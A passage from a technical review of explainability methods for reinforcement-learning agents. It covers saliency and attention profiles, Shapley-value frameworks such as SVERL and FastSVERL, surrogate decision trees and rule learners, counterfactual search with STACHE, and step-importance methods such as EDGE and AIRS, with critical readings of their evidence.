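When the agent was rewarded for following the route, its attention weight on the route was much larger, in line with the Pong result. But the weight halved in the third agent, although the reward for the route was unchanged. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a token group can lose weight because others gain it. The route makes up only 10 of the 280 tokens and would get 3.6% under equal attention, so a weight of 7.1% doesn't show that the first agent ignored the route.

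In some scenarios the second and third agents reacted in opposite ways to danger. In one, the weight on other road users rose with collision risk for the agent with the full reward (correlation 0.61) and fell for the other (−0.39). Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that only the reward can explain such reversals, because the agents also started from the same random seed. But they compared the attention of only one agent per reward, so they can't tell how much two agents with the same reward would differ. The agents also drove differently and so encountered different situations, and the figures for the first agent come from only three scenarios, against 50 for the others. The Pong results, from 50 agents per version, are much stronger evidence that reward shapes what a policy relies on.

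### A simulated arm with two senses

In the third case study, PPO agents controlled the muscle-driven arm using vision and proprioception. The dominant sense differed between the two tasks, although the arm and algorithm were the same. In one task, the agent uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Saliency on proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, then shifted to vision once the reward depended on the car's position. In the other task, the agent has four seconds to press the button that matches a displayed colour. Proprioception kept the larger share of saliency throughout, although vision's share grew.

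Beylier and colleagues suspected that the button-pressing agents had learned where the buttons were and reached for them without relying on vision. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 cm. These agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons than the original agents (p = 0.009, standardised difference 1.31), and their average score was far lower, at −4.5 instead of 76.4.

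The paper is inconsistent about the number of agents. The text and an appendix figure give three per task, but the caption of the main figure gives ten. The comparison of fixed and moving buttons must have used ten per group, because a difference of 1.31 then gives t = 2.93 and a p-value of 0.009, as reported, whereas three per group would give a p-value of about 0.18. The curves that show saliency moving between the senses may rest on only three agents.

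The low score is a bigger problem for the interpretation, because the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task. The comparison is therefore between working policies and mostly failing ones, and the extra saliency on the buttons could be a sign of unfinished learning. A more direct test would move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones. If those agents reached for the old positions, they would have been relying on memory and proprioception.

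### What carries over, and what the profile leaves out

In all four Atari games, most changes in saliency came early in training, and these early changes were broadly similar across algorithms. The differences between algorithms that appeared later broadly held across saliency methods. In Breakout, saliency for DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks with all four methods, although smoothed gradients also raised the bricks' share of saliency for A2C and PPO.

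Beyond that, each new agent needs its own profile and its own test. The procedure can be repeated wherever someone can label the objects. For Atari, the researchers read moving objects' positions from the game's memory, and for the arm they got the labels from the simulator. With a real robot's camera, a segmentation program would have to find the objects first, and its mistakes would end up in the profile. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels in the car-parking task, removing objects did the most harm with coarse labels, and mixing up labels did the most harm with fine ones.

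The selection of frames also limits what a profile covers. The researchers used only frames in which all the objects were present and none overlapped, which may exclude some moments when the ball meets a paddle or a brick. To compare agents on equal terms, they often used a fixed set of frames from A2C agents, so a DQN's profile could describe its response to situations it would rarely reach. In Breakout, frames from each agent's own play gave different amounts of saliency on the ball and bricks for DQN and QR-DQN at some points in training, but similar profiles at the end.

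Labels also leave out everything that is not an object. In the custom Pong, more than 60% of the saliency in gradient and blur maps fell on the background, so the profile left out most of each map. LRP maps had more of their saliency on the objects. Beylier and colleagues count this in LRP's favour, but a policy may well use the space around an object.

The links to behaviour come from the recolouring and ball-choice tests, not from the profiles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used the HackAtari software, which makes such tests easier to run in Atari by providing more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Most variations change or remove a specific part of the game, and a profile could help researchers decide which part to change first.

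Even with perfect labels, a profile has no entry for relations such as the distance between two objects, as Beylier and colleagues acknowledge. In their two-ball version of Pong, the balls look almost the same in greyscale, but the opponent's paddle always follows the first one, so an agent could tell them apart by checking which ball is level with that paddle. The profile would show some saliency on the ball and some on the paddle, but not that the policy was comparing their heights.

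## Can Shapley values define an explanation for every policy?

Methods that hide one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. Shapley values avoid this by measuring what each feature adds to every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. The formula doesn't require pixels or a list of actions, so it could in principle apply to any policy.

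### Dividing a result among features

A cooperative game has a set F of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives the result v(C) that each group C of players would achieve without the others. To explain a policy, researchers treat the features of its observation as the players. Suppose an agent earns a return of 0 when it knows neither its position nor its velocity, 2 when it knows only its position, 4 when it knows only its velocity, and 10 when it knows both. The features can join in two orders:

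| Order | Position adds | Velocity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Position first | 2 | 8 |
| Velocity first | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 10. Hiding one feature at a time would give position 10 − 4 = 6 and velocity 10 − 2 = 8. These scores total 14 because both include the benefit of having the two features together. In the Pong case, if either object alone is enough to earn 10, the ball and the paddle each get a Shapley value of 5, instead of the 0 they would get from hiding one at a time.

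For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every group C that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
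- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.

The proof determines how to divide a result only after someone has chosen v. Choosing v for a policy means deciding which result to explain and what the agent would do without some of its features.

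### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) proposed a framework called SVERL for making these choices. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends the framework and defines a separate characteristic function for each of three things to explain.

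Behaviour is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. If the agent knows only the features in C, the framework averages the policy over all states s′ that match s on those features, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

v(C) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a)

Of all policies that see only C, this averaged policy has the smallest expected squared difference from the original.

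The outcome v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent follows the averaged policy whenever it is in s and its full policy everywhere else. Any change in return therefore comes from the information missing in s.

The prediction is the value estimate. Its characteristic function, Σ p(s′ | s_C) V(s′), averages the value estimates over the matching states. The agent's actions stay the same.

In one of the framework's examples, a car passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, the route to the left would be just as short. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip without the 10 points. Direction and distance always get equal credit,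 because either one is enough to identify the junction. The table shows the contribution of each.

| Explained quantity | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn the car takes) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (value estimate) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the car could be at either junction, so the averaged policy turns right half the time. Reading the sign raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.5 to 1, and the two features share the increase. At the first junction, the sign changes the car's action but not its return, so both outcome values are zero. At the second, a random turn gives a return of 9 or −1, which averages 4, so the features share a gain of 5. The predictions start from the average value of 8.5 and move down to 8 or up to 9.

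An outcome value can also be negative. In one state of a small grid world from the 2025 paper, an agent would get a return of 6.83 knowing neither coordinate, 6.5 knowing only y, and 7 knowing x or both. The outcome value of y is therefore (−0.33 + 0) / 2, or about −0.17. The real agent sees both coordinates, so knowing y never lowers its return. The value is negative because outcome values depend partly on an averaged policy that nobody trained or deployed. Here, that policy picks the wrong action more often when it knows only y than when it knows neither coordinate.

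### Objections to earlier uses

Before 2023, most researchers who used Shapley values in reinforcement learning estimated them for an agent's policy or value function with SHAP, a software package that works with any machine-learning model. Beechey and colleagues called these uses "incorrect or incomplete" for several reasons.

Shapley values for a value function explain its predictions, but people may mistake them for explanations of behaviour or performance. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its value estimate is therefore zero in every state, and all nine squares get zero credit, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. Shapley values for the outcome give the most credit to the opponent's two squares. Shapley values for a value function can also give a nonzero value to a feature that doesn't affect the agent's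 behaviour. In a grid where the best action is always to go north, the y-coordinate gets −0.5 in the lower row because the expected return is lower there, although the agent would go north without knowing y.

Another problem arises when researchers apply SHAP to the numbers that label discrete actions, because SHAP averages them. If 0 means left, 1 means stay and 2 means right, the average of left and right is "stay". SVERL averages the probability of each action instead.

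SHAP also fills in missing features as if all features were independent, which is rarely true of an agent's observations. None of the earlier uses explained the return an agent actually obtains.

Some of this work is better called incomplete than incorrect. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that applying SHAP to real-valued actions gives a special case of their own behaviour values that fills in missing features differently.

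### How general is the definition?

The framework treats the policy as a function from features to actions, so the same formulas apply to a decision tree, a convolutional network or a transformer. For a recurrent policy, the action also depends on the network's memory, which would have to count as a feature or a group of features.

For continuous control, the framework explains the mean action μ(s) instead of a probability, and assumes that the spread around the mean is fixed. Each dimension of the action has its own set of Shapley values, so a robot with 12 joints and 30 sensor readings would have 360 values at each step. Anyone who wanted a single ranking of the sensors would again have to decide how much weight to give each joint.

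Averaging can also produce an action that the policy would never take. Suppose a robot steers around an obstacle with a mean action of −1 in half of the matching states and +1 in the other half. The averaged policy has a mean of 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. The outcome values would then credit the missing features with preventing a crash that the real policy would never cause. Beechey and colleagues develop the theory for continuous actions but give no worked example, because they would first have to estimate how often the agent visits each part of a continuous state space.

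### Filling in a missing feature

SVERL mainly fills in missing features from states that match the known features, which gives conditional Shapley values. SHAP usually fills them in from any recorded state, which gives marginal Shapley values. The two can lead to different conclusions about the same policy.

Suppose a Pong policy moves up whenever the opponent's paddle is high and ignores the ball. Half the time the ball and that paddle are both high, and otherwise both are low. When both are high, the probability of moving up is:

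| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opponent's paddle | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for the ball and 0.25 for the paddle, while the marginal ones are 0 and 0.5. Only the marginal values show the shortcut, because the conditional values would be the same for a policy that followed the ball and ignored the paddle. In the real game the two heights nearly always match, so conditional values probably wouldn't have revealed the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found.

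However, marginal values require running the network on frames with a high ball and a low paddle, which hardly ever occurred in training. Blurring causes the same problem. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional values because they consider a policy's response to an impossible state uninterpretable. They also argue that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, so it matters less that marginal values give exactly zero to an unused feature. But they accept that users who understand the assumptions may choose marginal values.

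Conditional Shapley values are suited to identifying which features carry information about the agent's choice. Identifying which inputs the network itself responds to requires marginal values or, better, an intervention that keeps the input realistic.

### The robotic lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared marginal values with a third kind, causal Shapley values. The policy it studied controls a robot arm that pushes or pulls a lever to a target angle. The policy receives eight numbers: three joint angles, how far the gripper is open, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. It outputs movements for the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

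These inputs are closely related, because moving a joint changes the gripper's distance from the lever. For marginal values, the researchers used KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP package, which ignores this relationship. For causal values, they imagined setting the known features by hand and let the others change as a result:

v(C) = E[f(x) | do(x_C = x*_C)]

Here f is the policy's output, x* is the observation to explain, and "do" means that someone sets the features instead of observing them. Setting features requires a causal order among them. The researchers put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and the distances, and finally the lever's angle. Setting the joint angles therefore changes the distances, but not vice versa.

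Remman and colleagues ran the trained policy on the real robot and examined three moments: pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and the causal method gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, KernelSHAP gave the two distances more than half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. At the moment of grasping, the causal method ranked the lever's angle lowest of all the inputs, while KernelSHAP gave it much more weight. They found the low ranking curious, since a robot should need to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suggested that the causal method had passed some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the order.

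They concluded that including causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. But this comes partly from the order they supplied, which favours the joints. The order also contains links they knew were doubtful. For example, their software required them to list the joint angles as causes of the gripper's opening, and to place the target angle somewhere even though it affects none of the other inputs.

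The researchers did not test either ranking by changing the robot's inputs. Which one is more relevant depends on why an input changes. If a joint sensor gives a false reading while the arm stays still, only that input changes, so the marginal values are more relevant. If the joint moves, the distances change too, so the causal values are more relevant.

### The cost of 2ⁿ subsets

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(C) for every subset C of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Eight features have 256 subsets, and 36 have about 69 billion. If each pixel of an 80 by 80 Atari frame counts as a feature, the number of subsets has more than 1,900 digits. Each v(C) is also an average over states, so the computation for one explanation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states.

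KernelSHAP reduces this computation by sampling subsets and fitting a linear model to the results. It fills in missing features from a set of recorded observations called background data. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested how much background data KernelSHAP needs on a simulated lunar lander and five simulated walking or swimming robots. The policies controlling them receive 8 to 27 numbers and output 2 to 8 continuous actions. Five or more background observations gave results reasonably close to those from 1,000, and cluster centres usually worked better than random samples. Explaining 1,000 states could still take hours.

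These results show that the estimates are stable, but not that they are faithful to the policy, because the reference values came from the same method and shared its assumption of independent features. Engelhardt and colleagues also compared each feature's importance with its effect on the return. The two often correlated, with notable exceptions in tasks where a small change in an action can make the agent fail.

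Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate SVERL's values. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in three steps:

1. One network learns the characteristic function. It receives states in which an impossible value marks each missing feature, and it learns to predict the full policy's action probabilities. Because many states look the same once features are missing, the best it can do is predict their average, which is v(C).
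2. A second network takes a complete state and an action and outputs the contributions of all the features at once. Its training minimises the squared error [v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈C} φ_i]² over many states and subsets.
3. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so that the contributions add up to the right total.

The position and velocity example shows why the second step works. Contributions that add up to 10 can't also match the returns of 2 and 4 for the single features. Among the pairs that add up to 10, φ_p = 4 and φ_v = 6 give the smallest sum of squared errors, (2 − φ_p)² + (4 − φ_v)², and these are the Shapley values. With more features, the method has to sample some subset sizes more often than others to get the Shapley values.

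Outcome values need another network to estimate returns, because the agent would behave differently for every combination of state and missing features. With n features, training a separate estimate for each combination would mean solving 2ⁿ reinforcement learning problems per state.

The table shows some of the largest problems researchers have handled and how they could check the results. The Mastermind games are versions of the code-breaking board game, and their features are the letters and clues on the board.

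| Problem | Features | States | Basis for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Mastermind | 8 | 53 | Exact values |
| Minesweeper, 4 by 4 | 16 | About 175,000 | Exact values, except that the 2025 paper estimates returns by simulation |
| Four-legged "Ant" robot | 27 | Continuous | The same method with more background data |
| Large Mastermind | 36 | At least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | No exact values |

In the small Mastermind game, all of FastSVERL's networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, but errors in the first network made the later ones less accurate. Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with a single random state that matches the known features. This halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact characteristic values.

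In the large Mastermind game, training needed about as many updates as in versions with 24 and 30 features, which suggests that the method can handle even larger problems. But a low training error in this game shows only that the second network has learned to explain the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. In one example, the unused rows of the board got almost no credit, in line with the nullity axiom.

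The experiments all use discrete actions. The researchers expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but they call continuous states a key challenge because an agent's recorded experience covers only a small part of the state space. Two recorded states will almost never share exactly the same joint angle, for example, so the method needs a model of which states count as a match.

### Reading the values

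Even exact Shapley values do not reveal a network's internal reasoning, and Beechey and colleagues warn against inferring causes from them. In 2023, for example, they explained why the y-coordinate mattered more than the x-coordinate to an agent driving a simulated taxi. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and that their explanation had considered only some of the combinations that go into a Shapley value. Their explanation had been plausible even though the numbers were wrong, which can also happen with saliency maps.

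The researchers recommend testing such interpretations and demonstrate a test in Minesweeper. Some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome values, perhaps because seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. The researchers calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. It was positive, as it should be if this interpretation is correct. They have not yet tested whether Shapley values help other people understand an agent.

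Summarising a whole policy with these values is also hard. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional contributions to behaviour or predictions average zero over the states the agent visits. In the road-sign example, the direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Averaging absolute values, as Engelhardt and colleagues do, avoids this cancellation but doesn't show whether a feature made an action more or less likely.

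Robots and cameras can provide thousands of features, which would make even correct Shapley values hard to interpret. Beechey and colleagues (2023) suggested calculating values for groups of features instead. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) first compresses each Atari observation into 16 learned features. This makes the calculation manageable, but someone then has to work out what each feature represents.

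## How far can a policy be explained from its behaviour alone?

Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the features, but they don't provide a rule for predicting the next decision. A surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the original, can provide such a rule. Training a surrogate usually takes only a record of what the original policy observed and did, and a way to query it for more actions. Other methods that rely on behaviour look for the smallest change that would alter one decision, or for the moments that determined an episode's outcome.

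### Training a tree to imitate a policy

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, ran trained networks in their environments, recorded many pairs of state and action, and fitted a decision tree to the pairs. A tree-fitting algorithm starts with all the states in one group and looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates the actions. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

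1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of the group's states in which the policy chose action k. Suppose the group holds 100 Pong frames, and the policy moved up in 50 and down in 50. The impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. The test "is the ball above the paddle?" might split them into one group with 45 ups and 5 downs and another with the reverse. Each group then has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The algorithm splits each group again in the same way, and every final group, or leaf, gets a single action.

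Ringer and Tokic allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average return of some of the networks and their copies. Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated robots.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander, discrete actions | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
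| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The researchers think the HalfCheetah and Walker2d copies did badly because 1,024 leaves were too few. Each leaf holds one fixed action, so the tree can produce at most 1,024 different actions, while the network can set six joints to any combination of values.

In the discrete Lunar Lander, the tree that copied the network scored far higher than the network itself. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. But to score so much higher, the tree must act differently from the network at moments that matter, which makes it a worse explanation of the network's behaviour.

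### Cutting the tree down

Nobody can follow a tree with 1,024 leaves, so Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees. Their main method counts how often the agent passes through each node and tries removing the least-visited nodes in batches. After each cut, it runs the smaller tree and checks its return. If the return is too low, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. To be accepted, the new tree must reach

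R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where R_prev is the return of the last accepted tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one round, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. If the original tree earned 200, with Δ = 10 and Φ = 160, then Γ is 190. After a tree that earned 185, the next must earn at least 175. After a lucky 230, it must earn only 190, so one good test doesn't block further pruning.

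This method did better in most environments than limiting the tree's depth or stopping splits once groups were nearly pure. In CartPole, it reduced a tree to six leaves without loss. In the continuous Lunar Lander, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. The returns varied so widely (the 32-leaf figure is 206 ± 91) that some of this change may be due to chance.

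The acceptance rule measures return but not fidelity, so a pruned tree can pass every check while agreeing with the network less and less often. The least-visited branches may also be the ones that handle emergencies, and emergencies that don't occur in the test runs don't affect the score. Ringer and Tokic add that the number of leaves is only a proxy for readability, since a large tree with familiar tests may be easier to follow than a small one with obscure tests.

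### Small errors that build up

A copy that chooses the same action as the network in 99% of recorded states will still make about ten mistakes in 1,000 steps. A mistake can lead the copy into a state that the network never reached, so it has no example to follow. It is then more likely to make another mistake and move further from the recorded states.

A copy that agrees with a policy in more states can still earn a lower return, because which states they differ in matters more than how many. Qian and colleagues copied a DQN for Lunar Lander in two ways. A decision tree chose the same action as the DQN in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the most probable action, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the DQN's return.

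A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces the drift by collecting examples where the copy goes wrong:

1. Run the copy in the environment and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the original policy what it would do in each of them.
3. Add these pairs to the training data and fit a new copy.
4. Repeat until the copy stops improving.

DAgger needs access to the policy, because old recordings don't show what the policy would have done in states it didn't visit. Its training data also covers only the states that some version of the copy reaches. In any other state, a tree returns the action of whichever leaf the state falls into, and the output doesn't indicate that the state is outside the training data. A linear rule can make larger errors. For example, if a policy's torque is twice the joint angle for small angles but never exceeds 1, a rule fitted to small angles predicts a torque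 of 4 at an angle of 2.

### Rules for continuous actions

An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate a diagonal boundary, such as "angle plus speed is greater than 1", by a staircase of many small tests. Its leaves also hold fixed actions, which suits a choice from a list better than a torque. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, changed both. Their trees split the states with tests of the form w · x ≤ b, a weighted sum of several features, and each leaf holds a linear formula for every dimension of the action. The method builds a copy in five steps:

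1. Record the states the policy visits and group them into clusters, so that states near the start of every episode don't dominate. Draw new states close to the cluster centres and ask the policy for its action in each.
2. Try many random planes through the data. For each, fit a linear formula to the actions on either side and measure the remaining error. If the best plane isn't good enough, refine it with an evolutionary search.
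3. Split each side again until a formula fits well, too few states remain or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. Drop features that barely affect the formulas, and merge neighbouring regions that one formula can cover.
5. Improve the result with DAgger.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth. The policy takes the car's position x and velocity v as input and outputs an acceleration. ORCAID reduced the policy to two rules that performed as well as the network. The acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region of the state space and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other. With x and v scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so each rule pushes the car in one direction, and the boundary between the regions determines when the push changes direction.

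Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested nine control tasks, the largest of which, HalfCheetah, has 17 inputs and 6 outputs. For each task they trained three networks and made three copies of each. They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, all combined with DAgger. ORCAID's copies matched or beat the others on return, except in HalfCheetah, where Cubist did slightly better, within the margin of error. The trees and RuleFit sometimes achieved less than 75% of the network's return. Cubist came closest to ORCAID but needed larger models. ORCAID was slower, taking about 30 minutes to produce a HalfCheetah copy, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

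The researchers also found that a smaller average error in the actions didn't always bring a higher return. In the inverted double pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles, even small deviations can topple them.

The evidence that people can read the rules is weaker. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models, rather than people, rate the copies from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. ORCAID averaged 4.3 in Mountain Car, against 2.1 for an ordinary tree. In Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and HalfCheetah, the tasks where a readable copy would be most useful, it averaged 2.6 in both, slightly below the ordinary trees' 2.8 and 3.0.

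### Copying a policy that plays from images

A tree that tests single pixels would be useless to a reader. ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, instead fits its copies of the policy to 16 learned features. These features come from the policy's image encoder, so each copy replaces only the last stage of the network. The method therefore needs access to the network and does not explain the visual processing.

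The researchers ran each policy for 1,000 episodes and copied it with a tree, logistic regression and linear regression. The table shows each copy's return as a share of the original policy's.

| Game and policy | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
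| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts an action's numeric label and rounds the result, which causes the same problem as averaging action labels with SHAP. Road Runner has 18 actions, so rounding can land on many wrong ones. The researchers also copied A2C policies, but in both Atari games these policies took the same action at every step. Every copy got a perfect score by repeating that action, so the score doesn't show how well a method can copy a policy whose actions vary.

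The Atari trees are hard to interpret even when they are accurate, because the 16 features have no names. For example, one path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree selects action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The inputs in Lunar Lander are physical quantities, so a path can be read directly. One path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and not rotating anticlockwise by more than a small amount. However, the trees that Qian and colleagues print stop after three levels, and the returns in the table are for the full trees, not these shorter, readable ones.

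They also asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four states, and to rate their trust in it. Someone could succeed at this task by following the tree, without understanding the network. A more basic problem is that the four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree on which they are supposedly based begins by testing feature 13. Nobody could have answered the questions from that tree, so the study is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

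### Searching around a single decision

A surrogate introduces its own errors because it interpolates the policy's actions between recorded examples. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids these errors by querying the policy directly for its action in every state considered. The method explains a decision by finding the robustness region, which is the set of connected states around the current one where the policy takes the same action. It also finds the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states where the policy takes a different action.

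"Closest" requires a distance between states. The user first describes each state as a list of factors. Numerical factors, such as a row or column, contribute the size of the difference between their values. Categorical factors, such as a colour, contribute 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The search then works outwards:

1. Start with the current state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Visit every state that is one unit away, such as one column to the left or one change of colour.
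3. If the policy takes the same action there, add the state to the region and visit its neighbours later.
4. If it takes a different action, record the state as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.

Because the search visits nearer states first, the first counterfactuals it finds are the smallest changes that alter the decision.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested this on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Its state has four factors: the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state, the taxi is on the passenger's square, and a fully trained DQN chooses to pick the passenger up. The region contains just three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or moving the passenger changes the action. A sensible policy should behave this way, since the destination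 doesn't matter until the passenger is on board.

In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The trained policy's region contains 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly drives north, and any single change to the state alters its choice, so its region contains one state.

The size of a region alone therefore doesn't show whether a decision is good. A small region is appropriate for a pickup but suspicious for ordinary driving. In MiniGrid, another grid game, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state whose region contains two states. The agent moves forward there, but almost any change to the state makes it turn. They describe the agent as being on a razor's edge, but a person still has to judge whether turning would be wrong in the neighbouring states.

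The method matches the policy's choices exactly, but only for discrete states. A joint angle is continuous, so the search has no next value to visit. Rounding would supply one, but 12 joint angles rounded to 10 values each have 10¹² combinations, and the region around one decision could contain billions of them. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals. One could treat each pixel of an image as a factor, but the smallest change would then be a slightly different shade of grey in a few places, which explains little.

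The choice of factors also affects which change counts as smallest. The passenger's location is a category, so moving the passenger across the whole map counts as one change, while moving the taxi the same distance counts as one change per square. If the passenger's location were given by row and column, the same policy could have a different smallest change. Some states in a region may also never occur in the game.

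### Which moments decided the result

A person who wants to know why an agent lost may care less about any one input than about when things went wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, look for the time steps that matter most to an episode's final reward. They need only recordings of states, actions and rewards, and never consult the policy. Their model learns to predict the final reward in three stages:

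1. A recurrent network reads the episode and summarises each step, as well as the episode as a whole.
2. A Gaussian process turns each summary into a number f_t. This is a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs. Here it adds two parts, one based on the similarity of the steps and one on the similarity of the episodes.
3. A linear formula predicts the reward: y = Σ w_t f_t + noise. The weight w_t is the importance of step t.

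Guo and colleagues tested the model on Pong and on two games in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, one player shoots at a goal that the other guards. To measure fidelity, they replayed an episode up to the longest unbroken stretch of important steps, replaced the actions there with random ones, and let the policy finish the game. The score is

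log(l/T) − log(d/d_max)

where l is the length of the stretch, T is the length of the episode, d is the change in reward and d_max is the largest possible change. A lower score is better. If randomising 5% of the steps changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.05 − log 0.5 ≈ −2.3. EDGE had the best scores in all three games, ahead of saliency and attention methods applied to similar reward predictors.

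The researchers also forced the agents to act randomly at the 30 steps that were most often important. In Pong, the win rate fell by 65 percentage points with EDGE and by 30 with the next best method. In the other two games, EDGE's lead was only one or two points. To repair the agents, the researchers tried random actions at the five most important consecutive steps of each lost game and saved any that turned the loss into a win. Using these saved actions in new games raised the agents' win rates by only 1.2 to 2.9 points.

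A step can predict the result without having caused it. In a lost Pong game, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss almost perfectly, but the agent may have made its mistake earlier, by moving so far out of position that no later action could change the outcome.

The basic version of EDGE also assigns step 100 the same weight in every game, even if the decisive shot comes at step 80 in one game and at step 120 in another. Guo and colleagues partly deal with this by also marking steps that are similar to the important ones. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, let the weights depend on the episode:

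r = Σ θ(x_i) · g(x_i) + b

Here x_i is a recurrent network's summary of the episode up to step i, and θ and g are two other networks. The value of θ at each step is that step's importance in this episode. An extra training term keeps the explanations of similar episodes similar.

Yu and colleagues applied AIRS to security and safety tasks: driving in a simulator, altering malware to evade a detector, carrying out a cryptocurrency mining attack, and spreading an attack through a simulated computer network. To measure fidelity, they divided the change in reward after randomising the steps a method chose by the change after randomising steps picked at random. AIRS had the highest ratio in every task. But when they randomised up to 30% of the steps in the driving task, the ratio fell below 1 for every method. A car that steers at random for that long crashes wherever the random steering starts,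 so this test works only for short stretches.

The mining task shows that an important moment isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers took the five states that AIRS selected most often and made the agent choose a different action in each. This lowered the reward for three of the states and raised it for the other two. Changing the action in only those two states raised the reward by 0.301.

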